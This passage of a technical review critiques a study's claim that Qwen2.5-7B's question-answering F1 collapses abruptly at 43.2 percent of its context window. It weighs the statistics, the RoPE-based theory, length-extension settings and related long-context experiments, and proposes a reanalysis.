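Wang, Min and Zou cite a correlation of −0.68 between length and F1 in the middle region as confirmation that the drop is abrupt, but a steady decline would also produce a negative correlation. Their other figures for this region fit a steady decline better than an abrupt drop. If the texts are spread evenly between 40 and 50 percent, a straight-line fall in F1 from 0.556 to 0.302 gives a mean of 0.429, which matches the published mean, while a single step at 43.2 percent gives 0.383. The straight line gives a standard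 deviation of 0.073 and the step gives 0.118. Random variation between answers would increase both, which could bring the straight line's figure up to the published 0.089 but would move the step's figure further from it.

This doesn't rule out a cliff, because the figures may come from the moving average. The middle region contains only about 50 texts, so a 50-text window would turn a cliff into a slope across the whole region. The same smoothing would hide a cliff in the plotted trend line.

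The definition of a collapse doesn't settle the question either, because Wang, Min and Zou require F1 to fall by more than 30 percent but don't fix the increase in length over which it must fall. The straight line from 0.556 to 0.302 counts as a collapse over ten points of context length, where F1 falls by 46 percent, but not over the first five, where it falls by 23 percent.

### The theoretical prediction

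Wang, Min and Zou also derive a cutoff from theory. Qwen2.5 encodes each token's position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of the token's internal representation by an angle proportional to its position. If the angle grows by θ per token, the rotation repeats every P = 2π/θ tokens. They argue that this repetition makes distant positions hard to tell apart, and predict a cutoff at 0.4 to 0.5 times P.

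With the paper's θ of 0.0001, P is 62,832 tokens, so the formula predicts a cutoff between about 25,100 and 31,400 tokens, or 19 to 24 percent of the window. The paper's stated prediction of 49 percent omits the factor of 0.4 to 0.5 and is P as a share of 128,000 tokens.

The value of θ is also wrong for this model. It corresponds to a RoPE base of 10,000, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the developers raised the base to 1,000,000 in the last stage of pre-training. With θ at 0.000001, the formula puts the cutoff at 19 to 24 times the maximum context length. RoPE also rotates different parts of the representation at different speeds, so two positions can still differ after one of those rotations has repeated.

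Wang, Min and Zou attribute the gap between 49 and 43.2 percent to two other limits, one on attention at about 42 to 43 percent and one on information at about 42 to 44 percent. They inferred both limits from the result they were trying to explain, without measuring either. They say that measuring them would require access to the model's internals, but Qwen2.5-7B's weights are public.

### A setting that could move the cutoff

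Wang, Min and Zou concede that they tested one model on one task, that combining two datasets may introduce bias, that four methods share a filter, and that more samples near the cutoff would help. They don't say how they configured the model for long inputs, which could matter just as much.

Qwen2.5-7B trained on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, a quarter of its maximum. To go further, it relies on two techniques, YARN and Dual Chunk Attention, that change how it handles positions. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives scores for the chat version of the model with and without them on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, and LV-Eval, a question-answering benchmark:

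| Benchmark | Length extension | 32K tokens | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | On | 89.4 | 82.3 | 55.1 |
| RULER | Off | 89.4 | 74.5 | 31.4 |
| LV-Eval | On | 49.7 | 48.0 | 41.1 |
| LV-Eval | Off | 49.7 | 33.1 | 13.6 |

Between 32K and 64K tokens, the LV-Eval score falls by 3 percent with the extension and by a third without it. The reported collapse lies in this range, so it may partly reflect a missing setting. However, both benchmark scores keep falling up to 128K, while Wang, Min and Zou report that F1 stays level after the drop.

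### Experiments that control the length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) changed the length of the input while keeping the questions the same. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, they inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays or blank space between the information and the question in short problems. With about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2 percent, so finding the information was not the main difficulty.

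Performance still fell when the inserted tokens were hidden from the model's attention, leaving only a gap in the position numbers. The length at which it fell depended on the task. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, Llama lost 21.1 points with 30,000 hidden tokens, and more than half of that loss was already present at 3,750. On school maths problems, it lost 19.6 points with 30,000 hidden tokens but only 4.3 with 15,000. A search for a cutoff could therefore find very different lengths for these two tasks in the same model.

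Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that hiding tokens does not isolate the effect of length, because it creates gaps in position that models were never trained on. In Liu's main task, a model must find a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible, neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96 percent of the time. When Liu hid the same filler, accuracy fell to about half. When the filler consisted of similar statements, many of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens was 11 to 21 percent.

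This is good evidence that the content of a long text can matter more than its length, at least for finding facts, but it comes from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters. Some kinds of added length do reduce performance. Liu also reproduced the loss from hidden tokens on MMLU with Qwen2.5-7B, and found that 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced the smaller model's MMLU score from 59.1 to 36.0 percent.

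Natural texts combine length and competition, since a longer novel usually has more passages that resemble the one a question is about. The most direct comparison with the proposed cutoff comes from Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, who tested the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the passage with the answer and filled the rest of the context with random Wikipedia passages, using 200 questions at each length:

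| Accuracy (percent) | 32K tokens | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 74.5 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| TriviaQA | 74.5 | 67.0 | 42.5 |
| PopQA | 82.0 | 74.5 | 91.0 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 | 50.5 | 24.5 |

The 91.0 for PopQA is probably an error, because accuracy was 41.0 when only 1 percent of the filler was replaced with passages on the topic of the question. In the other three sets, most of the loss comes after 64K tokens, but the collapse that Wang, Min and Zou report should be over by then. The results include no lengths between 64K and 128K, so they can't show whether the later loss is sudden or gradual.

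Gao and colleagues also show that accuracy depends heavily on the filler. With 128K tokens of one repeated passage, Qwen2.5-7B got 81 percent of the TriviaQA questions right. When on-topic passages without the answer made up a tenth of the filler, accuracy fell to 41 percent. When they kept the mix constant, accuracy still improved as they shortened the context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens. *MUDDLE* (2026) found a similar but small effect of content in GPT-5 mini, where on-topic documents did more harm than random ones of the same length.

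Broader surveys make a cutoff shared across models unlikely. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at lengths from 8K to 1 million tokens. When they extended the range from 128K to 1 million, the overall score fell by 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5 percent for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) also found that models lost very different amounts of accuracy between 32K and 128K tokens. But neither study tested lengths close enough together to locate a cutoff.

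### A reanalysis that would settle the question

Because the code is public, other researchers could regenerate the 1,000 answers and check the claim in four steps:

1. Plot every score, including the zeros and ones, separately for SQuAD and NarrativeQA. Report the share of right, partly right and wrong answers at each length.
2. Analyse NarrativeQA alone, with the story as the unit of analysis, and account for whether it is a book or a film script.
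3. Fit a smooth curve to the scores, search the whole range from 20 to 95 percent for a jump beyond it, and repeat the search on data simulated from the curve.
4. Run the analysis with the length extension on and off.

This would show whether the existing data contain any sign of a break, but about 50 texts between 40 and 50 percent are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The researchers need to set the length themselves to tell the two apart. They could take 200 questions about new stories, keep the passage with the answer at the same relative position, and add text from the same story until the input fills 38, 40, 42 and so on up to 52 percent of the window. That would require 1,600 answers, not many more than the original study.

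If F1 falls in a straight line from 0.556 to 0.302 between 40 and 50 percent, five of the seven steps between neighbouring lengths will each show a drop of about 0.05. If it falls abruptly, nearly all of the 0.25 drop will come in one step. Suppose the change in score for a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average change over 200 questions then has a standard error of about 0.02, so the two patterns would be easy to tell apart. A second version with neutral filler would show whether the extra length or the extra story causes the drop.

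The researchers should also test a model with a different maximum context length. Expressing the cutoff as 43.2 percent of the maximum suggests that it grows with the context window, but the researchers can't distinguish this from a fixed cutoff at 56,600 tokens by testing a single model. Qwen2.5-3B has a maximum of 32,768 tokens, so a cutoff at 43.2 percent would fall at about 14,200 tokens.
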